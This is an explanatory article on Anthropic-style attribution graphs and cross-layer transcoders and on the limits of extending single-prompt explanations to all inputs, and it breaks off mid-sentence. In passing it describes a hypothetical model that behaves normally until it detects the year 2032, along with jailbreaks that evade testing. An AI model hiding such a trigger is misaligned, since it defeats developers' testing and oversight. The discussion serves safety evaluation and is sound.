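# Attribution graphs for single prompts, and whether such explanations extend to all inputs

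## Explaining one output and making claims about every input

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. One of its newer tools is the attribution graph, a partial map of the steps a language model took to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) on one prompt. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic presented the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Knowing whether a model is safe requires knowing about every prompt it might receive, and it is far from obvious how to draw such general conclusions from graphs of single prompts.

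### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens and produces new tokens one at a time. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer then adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it.

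The layers come in two kinds. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Its neurons respond non-linearly to the vector at that position and add their combined result back to it. An attention layer moves information from one position to another. Its several attention heads run in parallel, and each head's computation has two parts.

The QK part (for "query" and "key") determines which positions the head reads. For the current position i and each position j up to it, the head computes a score xᵢᵀ·QK·xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and QK is a fixed matrix. It then converts the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The OV part ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies. The head multiplies each vector by a second fixed matrix, OV, and adds the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·OV·xⱼ to the stream at position i. For example, in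 a sentence about the state containing Dallas, the QK part might make a head at the last word read from the position of "Dallas", and the OV part might make it copy information about Texas. Once the weights Aᵢⱼ are fixed, the head's output is linear in the vectors xⱼ, so its contribution is easy to trace.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Most of a model's neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find the model's concepts by looking at individual neurons. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing over half the variance for only 5,203 (fewer than 2%) of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much weaker language model.

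One explanation is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are dimensions to hold them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it deliberately in very small networks. In one simple arrangement they observed, two concepts point in opposite directions along one dimension, so a single number stores both. Suppose the first concept is present at strength 0.8 and the second is absent. The stored number is 0.8, the readout for the first concept is 0.8, and the readout for the second is −0.8, which the network clips to zero, so both readouts are correct. If both concepts are present at 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each appears independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on only one input in ten thousand, so the network loses little accuracy by storing twice as many concepts.

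A space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so the same method can represent many more concepts. Each concept then corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts.

To recover the concepts, researchers train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity using a far larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is active on few inputs and often stands for a concept that a person can name, such as Texas. Nothing in the training guarantees that a feature will match such a concept, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

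A circuit is a set of model parts, either features or larger components such as attention heads, and the connections between them that together produce a behavior. To check that a proposed circuit produces the behavior, researchers use interventions, in which they change a feature or component inside the running model and see what else changes.

Before attribution graphs, circuit studies typically examined a whole task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". They generated similar sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. They traced the behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John"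 has already appeared, some steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

They knocked out heads by replacing each head's activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, since setting it to zero could disturb later layers that rely on the usual average. Some heads copy the name only when the heads that normally do so are knocked out. Removing a part can therefore activate a mechanism that the intact model was not using.

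Most of these measurements are averages over the template sentences. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but it needs no task chosen in advance and uses features, which are much finer units than heads. Ameisen and colleagues describe the "North Star" of circuit research as a set of interpretable units and connections that are valid globally, and say their own graphs fall short because they are valid only locally.

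### Three strengths of claim

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model did so partly through an intermediate step representing Texas. That finding could be used to support claims about this prompt alone or about a much wider range of inputs.

The most modest claim is that this mechanism operated on this prompt. Supporting it requires a trace of the computation and interventions on the same prompt that have the effects the trace predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They call their cases "existence proofs" and say they suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it.

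A claim about a distribution goes further. For example, a researcher might claim that if we replace Dallas with a city drawn at random from a given list of American cities, the model passes through a feature for the right state on at least 90% of prompts. To support this, the researcher has to state the distribution, sample from it at random, and apply the same test for the mechanism to every prompt in the sample. If 190 of 200 sampled prompts passed, the estimate would be 95%, plus or minus about three percentage points. If the researcher drops the prompts whose graphs are unreadable, the percentage describes only the readable cases. Even a perfect sample from this distribution would not show what happens when the question is in Spanish, misspelled, or inside a long document.

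An average over a distribution can also hide exceptions. Even if knocking out the state features greatly lowers the logit of the right capital on average, the model could use a quite different mechanism on a tenth of the prompts, and only results for individual prompts would reveal it.

The most demanding claims cover every possible input. A positive claim might be that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step whenever a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing some city. A negative claim might be that a bad mechanism never operates, so that no prompt leads the model to name a wrong capital while its features represent the right one. Checking cases cannot establish either claim. The small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ different ten-token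 prompts. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but supporting it takes a proof, based on the model's weights, that covers all inputs together.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that better causal evidence will extend a finding from one of these levels to the next. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from observed correlations, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a particular case. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If changing some internal activity changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the conditions tested, but does not show whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On the top rung, a researcher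 may learn that a certain change would have produced a refusal on one prompt. Joshi and colleagues hold that even this does not extend to other inputs without a further model of how the system works. Interventions mostly address how well a cause has been shown, which is a separate question from how many inputs it covers.

### Why alignment calls for the strongest claim

For a model to be aligned is, roughly, for it to act as its developers and users intend. Much of that is negative, since there are things an aligned model does not do, and a negative claim is only as good as its coverage of the inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that training improves a model's average performance over the training data, which leaves room for very bad outputs on very rare inputs. Those inputs need not stay rare. People who write jailbreaks go looking for them, and circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low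 probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then could easily contain no input that sets it off. (A model that can recognize a test raises a related difficulty.)

A proof covering every input may not be feasible, and a natural substitute is to show that the probability of failure is extremely small. Wu and Hilton write this probability as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D, where D is a stated distribution of inputs, M(x) is the model's output on x, and C is a check that returns 1 when the output is bad. This probability is hard to measure by testing.

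Suppose a developer runs n independent test prompts drawn from D and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Clean test prompts | Failure rate still plausible | Failures per billion queries at that rate |
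|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that low-probability events can become "eventual certainties" at such volumes. For example, a failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a test of a thousand prompts, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries.

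Testing more prompts lowers the bound only slowly. Wu and Hilton needed about four billion runs for each combination of model and input distribution to measure probabilities down to one in a billion, and their models had one to four layers. With fewer runs, the count of failures is nearly always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The 3/n bound also holds only for the distribution the test prompts came from, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

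Counting failures wastes information from a test. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behavior, even when that probability is tiny. They then fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This improves on the 3/n bound, but it assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the riskiest test queries indicate how risky the worst deployment queries will be. A model whose bad behavior is triggered by the year 2032 might give no such indication during testing.

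This is the main reason to look inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents methods for estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without running the model on concrete inputs. Hilton, who works at the center, argues that methods that use a model's internals are more promising for this than methods that use only its behavior. An attribution graph uses the internals, but it starts from a prompt that somebody has already thought to try. Lindsey and colleagues think that if their current methods found no problem in a model, this would probably be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

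## How an attribution graph is built for one prompt

To build an attribution graph, researchers take one prompt and the token the model produced next, and trace the computation back from that token to the words of the prompt. Attention layers are easy to trace once the attention weights are fixed. MLP layers are harder because each one sends its input through many non-linear neurons, so the effect of one concept on another across the layer depends on everything else in the input.

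Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by training a substitute for each MLP layer, called a transcoder. It receives the layer's input and learns to produce the same output, using features in place of neurons. The contribution of one feature to a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, times a number that depends only on the trained weights. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues started from a feature they wanted to explain, kept the few earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated the step for each of those.

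Ameisen and colleagues use the same core method, but they changed the transcoder so that one feature can write to many layers, added nodes for the transcoder's errors, and replaced the step-by-step search with pruning based on the whole graph.

### The cross-layer transcoder

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and some token position. The encoder, a matrix E(ℓ), turns it into a list of feature activations:

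a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

Each row of E(ℓ) is one feature's encoder vector. Its dot product with x(ℓ) is the feature's preactivation, which is large when x(ℓ) points in the direction the feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves a preactivation unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, so most features are off at any given token.

The decoder then reconstructs the MLP layer's output from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

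ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here the columns of the matrix D(k→ℓ) are the decoder vectors that layer k's features use to write to layer ℓ. A feature in layer 3 of an 18-layer model therefore has one encoder vector and 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output y(ℓ), added up over layers:

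Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

The sparsity loss adds up a penalty over every feature i in every layer:

λ · Σ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

In this formula, aᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a feature incurs most of its penalty for being active at all and little more for being very active. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ stops the transcoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoder vectors to compensate. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

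Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the research model's largest transcoder, and 235 in Haiku's. They estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-center AI chip.

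Cross-layer features make attribution graphs shorter. In many models the residual stream vector grows from layer to layer, so a layer has to amplify old information to keep it from being drowned out. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary per-layer transcoders had a path of length 7 that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder, all of these collapsed into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits something the per-layer graph showed, which is that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph describes a different mechanism with the same result.

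### Fixing the model to one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for the trained features. It computes attention as usual but uses the reconstruction ŷ(ℓ) as each MLP layer's output. A small error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so errors build up. Even the best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

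To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for the prompt they want to study. They run the original model on that prompt, record three sets of values, and hold them constant:

- The attention patterns, which are the weights with which each head reads from each position.
- The normalization denominators. Before a layer reads the residual stream vector, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size, and this divisor depends on the whole vector.
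- The error terms. At every layer and token position, the error term is the vector y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), the part of the true MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

Adding the error terms back gives every layer exactly the input it had in the original model, so all activations and outputs match the original. They match no matter how bad the transcoder is. If every feature were switched off, the error terms would contain the entire MLP output, and the final output would still match. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the features describe the computation.

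Freezing these values makes the steps between features linear, so contributions add up and doubling one doubles its effect. In the original model, the MLP neurons, attention patterns and normalization all prevent this. Suppose the normalization divides a vector by 10. If one feature's contribution doubled, the divisor might rise to 11, and every other contribution would shrink a little. With the divisor frozen at 10, the others stay the same. Freezing the attention patterns works the same way, and transcoder features replace the neurons. The only non-linear step left is the threshold at each feature, so a feature's preactivation is linear in the activations of earlier features.

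Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that agrees with it at a chosen point. For example, the line 9 + 6(x − 3) approximates the curve x² near x = 3, where both equal 9. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61, but at x = 5 the line gives 21 and the curve 25. Likewise, the local replacement model matches the original model exactly on the prompt it was built for, and less closely as the activity inside the model changes.

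The line is nearly right for small changes because it has the same slope as the curve at x = 3, but the local replacement model comes with no such guarantee. In the original model, changing a layer's input also changes the attention patterns, the denominators and the size of the transcoder's errors, so the two models can respond differently to even a small change. How closely their responses agree is called mechanistic faithfulness, and researchers have to measure it separately.

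### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation, with four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No |
| Feature | One feature that is active at one token position | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and position | No |
| Output | One candidate for the next token | Yes |

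Each feature gets one node for every position where it is active, and none if it is inactive. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the most likely next tokens as output nodes, taking as many as needed to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

An edge from a source s to a target t shows how much s directly adds to t:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source feature's activation and w(s→t) is the weight between the two features in the local replacement model. The weight comes from following the source's decoder vector to the target along every route that avoids other features. On a route that stays in the residual stream, the vector changes only through the frozen normalization. On a route through an attention head, the vector is also multiplied by the head's OV matrix and by the frozen attention weight between the two positions. The dot product of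 each arriving vector with the target's encoder vector gives one number per route, and w(s→t) is the sum of these numbers over all the layers that the source writes to before the target. The residual-stream part of this weight is the same on every prompt and is called the virtual weight.

Edges from embedding and error nodes follow the same rule, except that the token's embedding or the error vector replaces the product of the activation and the decoder vector. Edges into an output node use the vector that produces the token's logit, minus the average of such vectors over the vocabulary, in place of the encoder vector. These edges therefore explain how far the token's logit is above or below the average over the vocabulary.

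Because every step is linear, a feature's preactivation h(t) is the sum of its incoming edges:

h(t) = Σ A(s→t), over all sources s

If a transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant to the sum. The sum is exact for the preactivation but not for the activation, which has passed through the threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to diffusion models that generate images, therefore uses the preactivation. It adds that the sum is still informative when a feature is off, because it shows what kept the feature off.

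Researchers compute the edges with a backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, and treat the frozen parts as constants. Each pass starts from one target and finds all the edges into it. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features, so Hanna and Ameisen trace only from the 7,500 most influential ones. This takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

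### A small example with numbers

Suppose a model completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold". The following graph, with invented numbers, has two tokens, two features, one error node and one output. The "heat" feature is active at "hot", and the "say cold" feature is active at the last word, "is". The last column gives each edge's share of the total input to its target, using absolute values.

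| Edge | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "hot" → "heat" | from the embedding | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "heat" → "say cold" | 2.0 × 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Token "opposite" → "say cold" | from the embedding | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Error → "say cold" | from the error vector | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "say cold" → output "cold" | 5.0 × 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Token "hot" → output "cold" | from the embedding | −1.0 | 0.2 |

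The "heat" feature has a preactivation of 2.0. If this is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 2.0. The edges into "say cold" add up to 3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.0, which is the activation in the fifth row. The logit of "cold" is 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 above the average. The error node supplies a tenth of the input to "say cold", and the graph contains no explanation of that tenth because the error node has no incoming edges.

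The graph also predicts the effects of changing a feature. With "heat" set to zero, "say cold" would fall from 5.0 to 2.0, and the output would fall to 2.0 × 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6. With "heat" set to −2.0, the preactivation of "say cold" would be −3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0. This is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off and the output would be −1.0. These predictions need to be tested by experiment on the original model, which may behave differently.

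### Pruning by influence

Real graphs are too big to read because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues decide which parts to keep by calculating each node's influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect.

They begin by dropping the signs of the edges and dividing each edge by the total input of its target, which gives the shares in the table. Let Â be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The entries of Â cover paths of one step, those of Â² add up all paths of two steps, and so on, so the total influence of every node on every other is

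B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model. In the example the longest path has three steps, so Â⁴ is zero, and multiplying out confirms that (I − Â)(I + Â + Â² + Â³) = I.

The influences on "cold" in the example are as follows:

- "say cold": 0.8
- Token "hot": 0.2 directly, plus 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.48 through the two features, for a total of 0.68
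- "heat": 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Token "opposite": 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Error: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

If a graph has several output nodes, a node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by the probability of each token.

Pruning keeps the smallest set of top nodes whose combined influence reaches a chosen percentage of the total. The influences above sum to 2.28. If the threshold is 90%, the top three nodes reach only 86%. Adding "opposite" brings the figure to 96%, so pruning removes only the error node. A second round prunes edges, scoring each one by its share times the influence of its target.

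The usual thresholds are 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose them by hand to keep graphs readable, and call them arbitrary. Pruning at these thresholds typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, but the pruned graph explains less of the output. The graph for one acronym prompt had 236 nodes at a 95% threshold, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%.

Because the calculation ignores signs, influence measures how involved a node is, not whether its effect is positive or negative. In the example, the token "hot" scores 0.68 even though its direct edge works against "cold". When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, influence still predicted the effect on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

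### Labels and supernodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, and researchers have to work out what each one means. They look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, the output tokens it promotes, and the features it is connected to. Features in the early layers are often easy to label because they respond to particular words. Late features that promote particular words are often easy to label too. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

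Many features in a graph play the same role. In the main example of Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers treat them as a single step, called a supernode.

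The simplified graph has three main paths. The supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in its position in the acronym. These features promote a "say DAG" supernode, which raises the logit of "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, and also support the output. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph cannot show this effect because the attention patterns are frozen.

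The researchers use judgment to group features. Depending on the claim they want to make, they may group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar edges, or have similar effects on the output. They tried automatic clustering, but no single method covered all their cases. Later work, such as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), automates part of the task. A supernode diagram is therefore an interpretation of the graph, and two careful people could draw different ones. To avoid fitting the labels to the results, Lindsey and colleagues choose labels and groups before they measure the effects of any intervention.

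### Checking the graph by intervention

Everything so far describes the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers change features in the original and compare the effects with the graph. To change a feature, they compute its output at the new activation and put the result into the original model's MLP outputs.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so its effect can be counted twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the change in layer 2 may cause part of the change in layer 3. Adding the feature's full effect at both layers would then make the total too large.

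Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. The layers after the range run normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen. If the range is layers 1 to 5, a change to a feature in layer 1 will affect a feature in layer 3, but the layer 3 feature cannot pass the change to the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5.

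This limits what the experiment can test. Within the range, the direct effect of one feature on another must agree with the graph, because both are computed from the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and frozen attention patterns. Suppose the graph has a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of a token. When researchers suppress A, the fall in B comes "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The informative results are the effects on C and the output token. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, since these don't depend on how anyone interprets the features.

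In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations in one supernode at a time by −1. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a supernode for saying "DA", as the graph implies. However, suppressing the "say A" supernode had little effect on the output until they changed the factor to −5. That supernode contains only one feature, while the "say D" supernode contains six.

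These experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. For each supernode, the researchers used the range of layers that lowered the output logit most, and they call their choice of strengths ad hoc. They suspect that strong interventions are necessary because a supernode captures only part of the mechanism it represents. That may well be right, but an intervention strong enough to change the output could also push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

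An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so that the change can spread there too. This captures more of the knock-on effects, but errors can cascade through the repeated encoding and decoding.

### Open tools and the models they cover

Building Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have. Anyone can now build similar graphs for some open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and an online interface hosted by Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features. The library builds and prunes graphs and runs interventions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that it handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open work had stopped at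 2 billion. The library uses iterative patching by default but also offers constrained patching.

Each model needs its own trained transcoders, so the library covers only models that have them. Version 0.5.0 came out in April 2026. The table combines the list on the package's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, with Decode Research's release notes, *Releases*.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders |
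|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer, some cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | Per-layer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

Many of these graphs therefore use per-layer transcoders, while those in Anthropic's two papers use cross-layer transcoders. In an August 2025 post, researchers from five organizations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, compared the two kinds on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters.

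Software errors can also affect what a graph shows. According to Decode Research, software versions before 0.3.1, released on January 14, 2026, made the error nodes too large in some graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. The fault affected skip transcoders, which have an extra linear connection from input to output. The affected graphs make the features look less complete than they were.

Other groups have built their own tools, including Attribute, a library from the research group EleutherAI, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that Neuronpedia could produce graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B,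 using work by the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs list the features that cause an attention node to read from one position rather than another, so they cover part of what the original method holds fixed.

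## What the graphs leave unexplained

An attribution graph omits part of the model's computation, because transcoders make errors, the method freezes attention patterns, and only active features get nodes. It can also misdescribe the part it includes, if the transcoder reaches the same output as the original model by different steps.

### Error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues measured how far their transcoders' reconstructions were from the true MLP outputs. Averaged over layers, the normalized error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. These figures apply when every layer receives the correct input. When the replacement model runs by itself, errors build up, so the 18-layer model's replacement matched the original's next token only about 50% of the time.

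That 50% depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removes the easy tokens, on which the two models would usually agree, but also the tokens the original model got wrong, on which they might agree less often, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match on narrower prompts, taken from its own tasks, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, though the model and transcoders also differ.

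Researchers have found the same problem in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), a vision model performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late MLP layers, but worse when they replaced all layers at all positions. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in an image generator. The new images kept the overall composition and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

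Two scores measure how much an attribution graph depends on its error nodes.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Every path starts at one or the other. In the earlier example of a model completing "The opposite of hot is", the tokens "hot" and "opposite" had influences of 0.68 and 0.24, and the error node had 0.08, so the replacement score is 0.92.

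The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from tokens and features, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. In the example, the share is 0.9 for "say cold" and 1 for both "heat" and the output. With weights of 0.8, 0.48 and 1, the score is (0.72 + 0.48 + 1) / 2.28 = 0.96. A node whose input comes mostly from features counts as mostly explained, even if those features depend on errors further back.

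Ameisen and colleagues list a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one example graph built with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The graph is for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With per-layer transcoders, the scores for the same prompt are 0.78 and 0.37.

The replacement scores are lower than the completeness scores because errors compound with each step. If a fifth of the input to every step comes from errors, the share that can be traced back through two steps is 0.8² = 0.64, and through four steps 0.8⁴ = 0.41. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising the two completeness scores to these powers gives 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This rough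 calculation mixes two prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores better mainly because its paths are shorter, which is an advantage only if the original model's paths are short too.

Pruning a graph leaves more unexplained, because the influence of deleted nodes counts as error. In the acronym graph, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55, the default, and 0.58 with 27.

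A replacement model that better matches the original model's output doesn't necessarily produce a more complete graph. In the August 2025 post by Lindsey and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

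In some graphs, error nodes hide almost everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. The graph included refusal-related features just before the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. Many jailbreaks are also unlike typical text, so the graphs may be least complete on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

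It is unclear what the errors contain. A preliminary project, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, studied them in circuits built with sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activity at one point as a sum of features. Gemma 2 2B had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". When the researchers replaced an error term with its value from a sentence that needed the other verb form, the model shifted toward that form. This suggests that the errors include information about the sentence and are not merely noise.

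The same project measured faithfulness, which is how well a circuit preserves the model's behavior when everything outside it is replaced with average activity. On prompts where the model was confident, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.53 on average, where 1 is perfect. Few scores were near that average, because the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

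### Why a head reads from one position and not another

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, an attribution graph shows what each attention head copied but not why the head read from a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

One example is induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, so it correctly shows where the answer came from. But it doesn't show why the attention heads picked out "Sally" from all the earlier words. Presumably they did so because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before.

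The omission is worse with multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired part of this gap. They wrote both vectors in a head's attention score, xᵢᵀ·QK·xⱼ, as sums of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, with one feature from each position:

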